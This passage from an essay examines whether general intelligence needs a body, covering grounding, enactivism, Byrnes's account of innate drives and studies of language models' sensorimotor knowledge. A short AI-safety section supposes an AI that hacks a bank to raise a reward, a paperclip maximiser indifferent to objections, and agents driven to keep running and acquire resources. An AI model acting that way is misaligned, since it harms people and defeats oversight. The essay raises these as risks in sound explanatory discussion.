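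The failure of one robot doesn't show that Brooks had the wrong approach, but language models are a more serious problem for his argument. They acquired language and a great deal of expert knowledge without first acquiring the skills of an insect, so engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Brooks could reply that the models got their foundations from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies. That may well be true, but the developmental claim requires the machine itself to have a body.

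### Symbols and what they refer to

Dreyfus and Brooks were mainly concerned with what machines could do. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything to the machine itself, not just to the people who read its output. He was discussing symbol systems in a strict sense, which combine tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes.

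Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, which raises the same difficulty as the Hungarian one described earlier. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be hard but perhaps possible, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in similar circumstances using their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for a learner with no first language and no such knowledge, and that a purely symbolic machine faces a similar task.

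*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the argument precise by treating a dictionary as a network in which each word links to the words that define it. Because some definitions are circular, nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions. But a learner doesn't need outside help with every word. Suppose that someone knows "not" and "water", and looks up four other words:

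- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- ice: cold water
- steam: hot water

The first two definitions only lead to each other. But if the learner finds out what "hot" means by touching a kettle, they can work out the other three words from their definitions. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a learner must know before definitions can supply the rest, and suggests that those first words are probably learned through direct sensorimotor experience. The earlier study also allows for innate grounding. The dictionary argument therefore shows that a learner must understand some words without relying on definitions, but not that this takes a lifetime of bodily activity.

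Harnad proposed that a system could ground the meanings of words in its senses. The system first forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and uses these to tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn new words by description, and can recognise its first zebra after being told that a zebra is a striped horse. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural way to learn the features. His scheme uses senses but makes no obvious use of limbs, so it supports the need for perception better than the need for a body.

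A network that learns to name horses in photographs doesn't satisfy Harnad, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* by Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi. Bakshi reports that in 2024 Harnad described such training as replacing the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the machine receives the images as statistical encodings. But eyes also turn light into coded signals, so Harnad would have to explain why one kind of encoding counts as perception and the other doesn't.

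John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, leads to a similar difficulty. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, for Searle, adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". If Searle is right, a computer doesn't gain understanding by controlling a robot, so his argument doesn't support giving computers bodies. It also concerns understanding rather than capability, because the example assumes that the answers are already good.

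Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, it applies only to symbolic AI, and Harnad thought it had a solution. In 1990 he denied that neural networks were symbol systems in his sense, and a language model is a neural network. The question of what grounds a language model's internal states remains, but the dictionary example doesn't answer it. The model's training text also contains far more than definitions, including many accounts of what happened when people heated, dropped or ate things.

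### Having something at stake

Enactivism, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that thinking grows out of what an organism does to keep itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is good for it because without food it would fall apart. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the temperature doesn't matter to the thermostat. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) treats embodiment as a self-producing system's dependence on its environment, not just as having a physical form. The environment matters to the system because of this dependence. *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms can't.

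This enactive standard is much harder to meet than Brooks's. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger depends on its surroundings in a sense, but it doesn't grow or replace its own worn parts, so it fails the test, as the language model does. Someone who accepts the test can't recommend ordinary robots as the solution without contradicting themselves.

Enactivism is more plausible as an account of motives than of capability. Bruiger connects the two by arguing that AGI researchers would have to re-create an organism's condition to get the autonomy and general capability they want, which may not be feasible, or may produce something nobody can control. But something can be capable without being autonomous, like a surgeon whose hospital chooses the patients. A program that designs bridges has to identify the relevant facts, and the load on the bridge determines which facts those are,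 whether or not a collapse would matter to the program. An enactivist could answer that an organism learns what matters across its whole life, instead of one task at a time, because it has something to lose. That might be true, but this claim about learning needs evidence that a system learns less from assigned goals.

### Everyday tasks and the examples we have

More recent defenders of embodiment have had to account for language models. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a position paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) concede that machines already have many human-level intellectual abilities without bodies, but argue that the combination of abilities that makes up AGI can't emerge without a body.

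One reason they give is that people want AGI mainly for general-purpose robots, which need to control a body. They anticipate the objection that AGI could mean abstract planning, with movement left to robotics. They reply that vision and language could be excluded in the same way, and that plans depend on physical details anyway. A route across a building is no use if the ceiling is too low or the floor can't bear the load. This example shows that a planner needs information about bodies and buildings. But architects plan for wheelchairs and forklift trucks without having bodies like those, so it doesn't show that a planner needs to have the body it plans for.

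Tan and Jaiswal also say that language is only an interpretation of reality. The answer to "Can I eat this banana, and why?" may depend on who owns the banana, whether the questioner has allergies and whether the fruit is made of wax. Even if only ripeness matters, they argue, the explanation ultimately rests on other people having eaten similar bananas safely. That is true, but the bodies in this explanation belong to other people. Most of us know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous because someone else ate one, and we can know this just as well from reading it in a book.

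They also argue that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, recognising it will depend on the judgement of experts, and that most discerning researchers won't be convinced until a robot has coped with the uncontrolled real world for an extended period. They may be right that this would be the most convincing demonstration, since a robot can't deal with a physical problem such as a spilled drink just by talking. But that doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues have also since said that they are convinced by systems without one.

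*NeuroAI and Beyond*, published in January 2026 after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. It argues that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Many animals also learn and adapt to changing surroundings without language, and their behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with ours.

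But these examples have many other things in common. Humans, dolphins, chimpanzees and octopuses all have cells, DNA and a metabolism, and few people think that general intelligence requires DNA. The human and octopus lineages separated more than 500 million years ago and developed large brains independently, which is some evidence that very different kinds of bodies can support intelligence. But their common ancestor already had a body, and natural selection only works on things that survive and reproduce. Evolution could not have produced an intelligence without a body, so the absence of one in nature is not much evidence that there can't be one. Similarly, only humans had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match before 1997, when a computer did it.

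Language models are missing from the list of agreed cases partly because they have no bodies, which is one reason people disagree about whether they are intelligent. Bakshi uses an even smaller sample, counting human intelligence as the only known case of general intelligence, and warns against mistaking a sample of one for a definition. According to Pothos and Widdows, many animals have the other ingredients of the highest human achievements but lack complex language, while chatbots have the language but lack a body. Because humans are the only known case with all the ingredients, it is hard to tell from existing examples which ones are essential.

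The examples do show that the embodied route has worked at least once, which favours the practical claim. This evidence was stronger when no other route had produced much.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests that language models may already have "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be key to the "actual" kind. As a claim about capability, this has the same weakness as Feser's comparison with stage magic. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, so calling a model's intelligence simulated doesn't show that it is less capable.

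### Would a simulated body do?

Many defenders of embodiment don't require a physical body. The definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* covers any physical, biological or simulated system that is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings, and keeps its identity over time. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows a virtual environment, but they want the final demonstration to take place in the real world, which is less predictable than any simulation and can't be restarted.

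In the 1980s Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi classified objects by their role in the action, for example as a block close enough to kick, and a rule then produced the response. Dreyfus liked the focus on possibilities for action, but objected that the programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant, and that Pengi learned nothing. His complaint applies equally to Brooks's physical robots, so giving Pengi a body would not have solved the problem.

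A simulated body could satisfy the developmental claim if the simulated world were rich enough to keep producing situations its designers hadn't foreseen. It could not satisfy an enactivist, because a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. The practical claim depends on cost. A simulated robot can fall a million times without needing repairs. But Bakshi cites work from 2018 in which skills learned in simulation transferred imperfectly to real machines, even after researchers had randomly varied the simulated physics.

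Accepting simulated bodies also brings the two sides closer. Ma and Narayanan, who deny that intelligence needs a body, still require an environment with consistent rules in which the system can act and observe the results. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again has such an environment, though it has no shape, weight or physical location. If a body helps by providing feedback, this program already gets some of that benefit. If physical experience itself is what matters, defenders of embodiment need to show which abilities can't be learned without it.

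### How far the evidence goes

Bakshi accepts much of the case for embodiment and lists it among 23 constraints on general intelligence, citing the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience. For instance, we speak of grasping an idea and of prices going up, and Lakoff and Johnson think such phrases reflect how the concepts themselves are organised. Bakshi finds convergent evidence that human concepts are grounded in sensing and moving, but judges that the strong claim, that no system without a body could be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence".

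This verdict is hard to reconcile with Bakshi's own method, which is supposed to admit a constraint only if every general intelligence would need it, not just human intelligence. If the evidence doesn't fully support the strong claim, embodiment hasn't passed that test.

Bakshi instead defends the moderate position that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. Even this goes further than the evidence about human concepts. People learn "up" by standing and climbing, but that doesn't show that a system without a body couldn't acquire a concept that serves the same purpose. People born blind may lack something that sighted people have, but they use colour words sensibly and can know that red is closer to orange than to green.

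Bakshi also considers robots that combine a language model's abilities with training on real movements. Bakshi accepts that the movements provide a real sensorimotor signal, but objects that these robots learn in the wrong order. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", while the robot gets most of its concept from text and captioned images and learns to pick up cups afterwards. This differs from human development, but it doesn't show that the robot is less capable. Engineers could test that by training otherwise similar robots in each order and giving them unfamiliar things to pick up.

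## The case that learning ability and human motives come apart

Enactivists hold that a system must have something to lose before it can be intelligent. On the middle view, which accepts only part of this, human motives come from innate drives that a body and an upbringing then shape, but a machine doesn't need those particular drives to learn as well as a person. A machine could learn medicine as fast as a good student without caring whether patients live or what its teachers think of it.

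### A part that learns and a part that rewards

The most detailed version of this view comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It starts out producing useless outputs and improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. Some trigger reflexes, such as the one that makes a mouse run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which could be a diving hawk. Others, the innate drives, supply rewards.

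On this account, the learning part learns how to get rewards but doesn't determine what is rewarding. Similarly, the same learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game its reward comes from. Byrnes thinks that a squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in roughly similar ways, and that squirrels and people want different things largely because their rewards differ. An adult's explicit goals depend on both learning and rewards. For example, someone who has learned what a mortgage is may want to pay it off because debt is frightening, though no gene specifies that wish.

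Byrnes argues that even the desire for justice must ultimately come from innate rewards. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned several board games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and so would never develop a desire for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. The MuZero example shows only that a learner of that kind needs some reward. The rodent evidence is more direct, but parenting in rodents is very different from a person's desire for justice.

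Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about Byrnes's account of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his account as a remarkable synthesis, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that the cortex contains a good deal of innate structure. The middle view could still hold if Pinker were right, because an inborn grasp of grammar would be knowledge, and someone can have knowledge without wanting anything in particular. Evidence that people learn well only because they have human motives would damage the view.

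Byrnes accepts that general intelligence probably needs a few drives. Curiosity is his main candidate, at least early in training, and a tendency to attend to speech and faces may be another. He thinks it can do without compassion, guilt, hunger and disgust. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand science, language and themselves perfectly well, and carry out elaborate plans, despite very weak social instincts. This is good evidence that a capable mind doesn't need compassion. It is weaker evidence that a machine could be capable with no human drives at all, because a sociopath still gets hungry, feels pain and wants things from other people.

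Byrnes is "somewhere in the middle" on whether general intelligence needs a body. He thinks a learner must be able to act, but the action could be as slight as calling up a book and opening it at a chosen passage. His example is Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. Nolan is a better example than Hawking, who grew up with a working body. But Nolan could still feel hunger and pain, so his life shows only that a mind can develop without much use of the limbs, not that it can develop without any signals from a body. Byrnes replies that if such signals matter, engineers can add a virtual body or simulated hormones. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't settle how much of a body they would have to simulate.

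### How a wish for approval might develop

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a mechanism for social motives, and *Social drives 2* (2025) follows its effects into everyday life. Imagine a baby, Nina, whose father turns to her and smiles:

1. Circuits in Nina's brainstem respond to the face and the eye contact. They raise her arousal and draw her attention to her father. They detect crude visual patterns and involve no concept of a father.
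2. Another part of her brain has learned, from her own experience, which thoughts go with feeling pleased. Her father's smile now brings pleasure to mind.
3. For a fraction of a second, the same brainstem response turns her attention away from her own bodily sensations. The thought of pleasure is therefore about her father's feelings, and the Steering Subsystem registers that he seems pleased.
4. Nina's brain classes her father as a friend, so his apparent pleasure produces a reward. If it classed him as an enemy, his pleasure would be unpleasant to her.

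This explains why Nina likes her father to be happy, but not why she wants his approval. Byrnes answers that the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks at her or calls to her, which is usually when that person is thinking about her. Nina therefore learns to want people to be pleased with her, as well as happy in general.

A simple formula captures the main idea:

reward = F × A × P

F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. A is Nina's momentary arousal, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the encounter feels important. P is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. With made-up numbers, praise from a favourite teacher might give 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. The same praise from a small cousin, whom Nina likes just as much but doesn't find important, might give 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly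 cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolised him. The formula also shows why Byrnes suspects that low arousal is the root of sociopathy. If A is always close to zero, every social reward is weak, while hunger, which doesn't depend on A in this way, stays just as strong.

At eight, Nina begs adults to watch her win a video game and is delighted when they do, even if they are obviously bored. She assumes they feel what she would feel. With experience she gets better at telling what impresses people. At thirteen she copies seventeen-year-olds, whose opinion feels important, and ignores the tastes of forty-year-olds. By adulthood, merely imagining approval gives her a faint reward, which she feels as pride. She keeps a promise nobody else knows about and thinks of honesty as part of who she is. Byrnes suspects that many people picture how they look to others thousands of times a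 day, often without noticing.

Nina's upbringing determined what she wants approval for. Among other friends, she might have taken pride in skateboarding or rigorous philosophy. But on Byrnes's account, her upbringing did not create the wish for approval. A robot that grew up in the same family without the innate reward could learn what the family admired and still not want to be admired. Byrnes also attributes most personality differences between adults of the same culture to the strength of their innate drives, citing heritability research. Other defenders of the middle view could give childhood more weight.

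Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictions but calls the specific social circuits speculative, and nobody has identified the cells that would track friends and enemies. Those cells would be hard to find in people because the human hypothalamus is too small to see easily with brain scanners, a researcher told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. A simpler possible explanation is that babies come to value smiles because smiling people feed and comfort them. That would explain how approval becomes rewarding without an innate social reward, but it doesn't easily explain why some people from ordinary families care so little about approval.

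Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks social desires are innate. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he felt strongly they were "baked in" but didn't know how evolution had done it. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because genes can connect the brain's reward system to the nose. No sense organ detects whether one is in good standing with one's neighbours, so a large part of the brain has to combine many pieces of information to work it out.

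Sutskever considered whether genes mark a fixed location in the brain and make activity there rewarding. He rejected the idea because some children have half of their brain surgically removed and all their brain regions end up in the remaining half, so the locations can't be fixed. He said he knew of no good hypothesis. Byrnes's mechanism is an attempt at one. It starts from things that genes could plausibly specify, such as a response to eye contact, and leaves the rest to learning. The two disagree about how universally people care about what others think of them. Sutskever observed that even people with serious emotional problems tend to care about their social standing, whereas Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel little or no reward from approval.

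If Byrnes is right, human motives depend on a particular set of rewards, and a body matters mainly because it supplies some of the reward signals. Someone who holds the middle view can then argue that a machine without a body wouldn't get human motives just by learning well, and that engineers don't yet know how to put them in, but not that such a machine could never have them.

### Intelligence without human feelings or goals

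Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California has defended both halves of the middle view. He and Ma argued that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. In *Don't Treat Embodied Intelligence as Human*, a July interview with Ning and Yang (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that embodied AI would surpass people in some respects but never have human emotions and thoughts. The two claims are compatible because the first is about capability and the second is mainly about feeling.

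Narayanan has worked for nearly thirty years on machines that interpret emotion. His early work included software that analysed what couples in crisis said and whether the partners moved towards or away from each other. He thinks such systems can read voices, faces and physiological signals accurately, but he considers this calculation from data, without bodily emotion or the experience of sharing someone's feelings. So he thinks a companion robot may listen to its owner's troubles but shouldn't take a person's place in saying "I understand you".

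Narayanan was talking about machines with bodies, so he evidently doesn't think a body is enough to produce human emotion. But his "never" is too strong. His reason, that present systems calculate from data, doesn't rule out feeling in future machines unless calculation and feeling exclude each other, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals could vary independently, like positions along two axes at right angles. For example, a machine might be brilliant at engineering and have no final goal except to make as many paperclips as possible. It could predict that people would object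 without treating their objections as a reason to stop.

Legg and Hutter's framework illustrates the thesis, because the calculations that make an agent good at earning rewards are the same whether the reward is for curing diseases or making paperclips. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions in extreme cases. For instance, a very simple system couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

Some philosophers would reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth wanting and then want it. Byrnes answers that if someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and no explanation will move you unless it connects to something you already care about. He adds that sociopaths can answer questions about justice correctly without feeling any desire to act justly. This doesn't prove that moral knowledge could never motivate a perfectly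 rational being, but it shows that people can understand ethics without caring about it.

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't predict which goals real machines will have. Machines with different goals could still behave alike in some ways because, as Bostrom argues, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and to acquire resources.

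### Building in fellow feeling

If the middle view is right, developers could build a machine that learns as well as a person and is indifferent to people. Byrnes thinks this is the likely outcome if they build systems that learn the way the brain does, because such systems need a reward function and programmers can choose any they like. Someone who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. That works well while the AI knows only ordinary ways to earn money, but a more capable one might borrow heavily or hack the bank. Greater intelligence would make the problem worse, because the AI would find more ways to raise the balance and nothing in its reward function would make it care about the people it harmed.

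Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, suggested at the Ai4 conference in August 2025 that developers give AI something like "maternal instincts". He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby has this control because its mother finds its crying hard to bear and wants it to thrive.

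Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to develop cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He said he had long proposed AI that could pursue only the goals people gave it, within fixed guardrails including submission to humans and empathy.

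Li's objection is a good one even if Hinton's plan works. Mothers overrule babies about when to sleep and what to put in their mouths, and few adults want an AI to care for them that way. Hinton's example shows that an innate drive can make a more capable mind serve a less capable one. But maternal care took a very long time to evolve, is mostly directed at a mother's own children, and sometimes fails. Engineers would also have to know how it works before they could copy it, which is the gap in knowledge that Sutskever described.

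Byrnes hopes to fill that gap by working out the human circuits and deciding which to copy. An obvious change is to fix F in the formula at a positive value, so that the machine treats everyone as a friend and never enjoys anyone's suffering. But Byrnes points out that the circuit uses the machine's own feelings to recognise other people's, so leaving out an emotion such as spite might make the machine bad at recognising it in others. The wish for approval makes people helpful, but it also leads them to flatter, lie and compete for credit, and powerful people tend to surround themselves with flunkies.

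Sutskever suggested to Patel that companies should aim for AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too and might model other beings with the same circuits it used to model itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them equally might not put people first. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. His argument also assumes that the AI will be sentient, and that modelling someone's feelings leads to caring about them, although a skilled con artist can model a victim's feelings very well without caring about the victim.

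Another proposal is to give AI something like the body's ability to keep itself in balance. According to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues propose this and expect it to favour empathic behaviour. They point out that animals survive by keeping their internal state stable and estimating risks to themselves and their group, and that this limits what they do. However, concern for its own stability could just as easily make a machine selfish. For example, a starving animal may regulate itself well and still steal another's food. On Byrnes's account, caring about others needs a reward of its own, which a machine wouldn't acquire merely by having something like hunger.

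### Whether motives are part of learning ability

One objection to the middle view is that motivation is part of intelligence and so can't be separated from it. Ma and Narayanan count motivation as part of intelligence, and Byrnes's remark about MuZero suggests the same. But both arguments require only some way of ranking situations, such as by bank balance.

A stronger form of the objection is that people learn well because of their particular motives. Children learn a language partly because they attend to faces and voices, and they pick up skills by copying people they want to impress. If Nina hadn't cared what other people thought of her, she might have learned much less from them. Human learning ability would then depend on some of the drives that are optional according to the middle view.

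Byrnes can accept part of this, since he already suspects that a general learner needs a drive to attend to language and human activity. He also thinks that a machine could stop needing innate curiosity once it knew that exploring was useful. A chemist can look for surprising results only because they often lead to better solar cells. Knowing that experts are worth copying might similarly replace a wish to impress people. Replacing these drives is difficult at the beginning, when the learner does not yet know what is useful.

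Developers can get around that difficulty by choosing what the machine studies. A language model doesn't need to find human speech interesting, because its training consists of human language from the start. That is evidence that a system can acquire much of what people know without wanting their approval, though not that it learns as quickly as a child. The middle view will remain partly a conjecture until some machine learns that quickly. Sutskever also suspects that emotions shape the human value function, but a machine would need human emotions for its own value function only if nothing else worked equally well.

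### Whether text can pass on motives

The other objection is that a machine without a body or innate drives might acquire human motives from human writing. Novels, letters and arguments record what people wanted and what they did about it. A network that learns to continue such texts must keep track of these motives to some extent, and may then act on them.

Byrnes distinguishes language models from brain-like systems. He thinks that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, a process he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches someone apologise may or may not want to do the same, but a model trained to predict an apology thereby learns to produce one. Byrnes thinks this helps to explain why language models usually follow instructions sensibly. He doesn't expect the benefit to carry over to brain-like systems, which would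 learn mainly from rewards.

This concession weakens one of Byrnes's arguments for innate drives, which is that a cortex without them would learn only what *is* the case, and that nobody can derive what *ought* to be from that alone. A model that predicts the next words of a kind person, and then outputs its predictions, will often do what a kind person would do. It can do this without deriving an "ought" from an "is", because it copies the choices of people who already had motives. So even if every human motive began with an innate drive, a machine could get something that works like a motive by imitating people.

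Whether this counts as a motive depends on more than what the model writes. If a model looked for ways to help that nobody had suggested, kept trying when the obvious ones failed, and gave up an easy reward to do so, it would be reasonable to say that it had a motive to help, whether or not it felt anything. The motive might still be fragile, because further training for a different reward could change what the model had copied. Nina's wish for approval has more support, since innate rewards keep reinforcing it throughout her life.

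## Can the physical world be understood without a body?

Someone who can't ride a bicycle may still know what each gear is for and correctly predict that a rider who brakes too hard with the front wheel will go over the handlebars. Knowing facts about the physical world, predicting what will happen in it and acting skilfully in it are different abilities, and a body might be necessary for one of them but make little difference to another.

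### What language models know about smelling, touching and moving

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine ratings of about 4,442 English words to find out how much of human experience a machine can recover from language. The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities that don't refer directly to a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses (the usual five, plus sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, including the hands and the torso.

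Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They had to change one phrase because a model would answer that it had no body when asked how much it experienced a flower by smelling. The researchers instead asked how much "human beings" do.

People disagree about such ratings, so it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with them more than they agree with one another. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's agreement with individual people was clearly lower than those people's agreement with one another. The table counts the combinations of model and scale for which it wasn't.

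| What the scale measures | Examples | Model about as close to people as they are to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a sense nor a movement | Pleasantness, excitement | 16 of 28 |
| A sense | Smell, touch | 4 of 24 |
| A movement | Hand and arm, torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on senses and movements. Even so, its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness but only 0.66 for use of the hands and arms. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the words identically.

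GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The benefit seems to extend to touch, which makes sense because things that look rough usually feel rough. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Xu and colleagues also mention that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images can't be the only way to reach that level.

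Xu and colleagues conclude that for human-like concepts "a considerable degree of sensorimotor input appears essential". That may be true, but the ratings measure resemblance to people, not knowledge of the things rated. A botanist born without a sense of smell might give "rose" an unusual rating and still know more about roses than anyone in the survey. Xu and colleagues also suggest another reason for the poor results on movement, which is that people seldom write about it. Descriptions of picking a flower, for example, rarely mention how the torso moves.

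If unwritten information is the problem, supplying it should help. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that it does in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings, then tested how closely its judgments of which English words are similar in sensation and movement matched people's. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved the model's ratings of English words, including those for movement.

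So a model can come much closer to human ratings without a body, though it does so by learning from people who have bodies. Its learning may also be fairly shallow. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings hardly improved, which suggests that part of the gain from the other training was skill at the rating task.

Newer models' ratings are closer to people's, even without special training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on scales such as colour, taste and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, and the practical maximum is about 0.87 because people disagree with each other. Larger models generally scored higher.

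But the same models did badly when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. A person who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more words that just go with the noun, and fewer feelings, than people did. The researchers also compared which nouns drew sensory, emotional, social or purely verbal answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against a practical maximum above 0.9, and larger models did no better.

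The models have therefore learned a good deal about what people feel and sense, and can report it when asked, but they don't produce it spontaneously. This makes them less like people, but whether it makes them less capable depends on the task. It could weaken a model's poetry without harming its engineering. The lack of a body is also not the only cause, because Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were moderately closer to people before the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

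### People born without sight or without arms

Language models differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a gap in ability to any one difference. People born without a sense or a limb allow a cleaner comparison, at least for that sense or limb.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and also understood why (National Eye Institute, 2021). They had learned an explanation that they could apply to new cases, as well as a list of facts. This contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who thought that nobody could truly understand colour without seeing it. On his view, a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but could not truly understand what that meant.

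Blind people's knowledge of appearances has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier experiments in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. A dairy cow usually outweighs a brown bear, so the sighted participants may not have been better informed. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people describing objects and animals mentioned about 1.5 times fewer visual features, such as colour or shininess, than sighted people, but about 1.2 times more features of some other kinds, including shape, the texture of things people can handle and animal sounds.

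These results count against the idea that understanding a property requires the sense that detects it. They are weaker evidence about machines, because blind people have still peeled bananas and walked round cows. Other senses can partly replace sight, and language can supply much of the rest. Nobody has shown that language could replace all of a person's senses at once, and testing this would be unethical.

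According to some theories, we recognise what other people are doing by unconsciously imitating their movements. Someone watching a violinist, for example, would faintly prepare to move a bow. If so, people who have never had arms should find it harder to recognise arm movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this prediction with five people born without upper limbs. The participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips began at a third of a second and gradually became longer, and the researchers recorded how much of each action a viewer needed to see to recognise it. All five did as well as people with arms.

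A second test used films that reduced the actor to 12 moving dots marking the head and several main joints. Three of the five viewers had unusual trouble with arm actions, but the other two did not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded at the time that vision alone could be enough even with films this sparse.

They later changed their minds in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which added three more people born without upper limbs. As a group, the eight participants still recognised ordinary clips as readily as the 27 people in the comparison group. But with the dots, the seven who had legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm actions, while the comparison group recognised 14. The two groups were about equal on leg actions, at 18 and 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the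 comparison group on both arm and leg actions.

Experience of moving one's own arms therefore seems to help when the view is poor, although people can manage without it when the view is good. This result fits the practical claim for embodiment much better than the constitutive one. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* by Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) lends some support to the developmental claim. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands in judging whether a pictured hand was left or right. They also differed from people who had lost a hand later, so having once had the hand seems to matter. However, judging pictures of hands is a very small part of intelligence.

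### Kittens on a carousel

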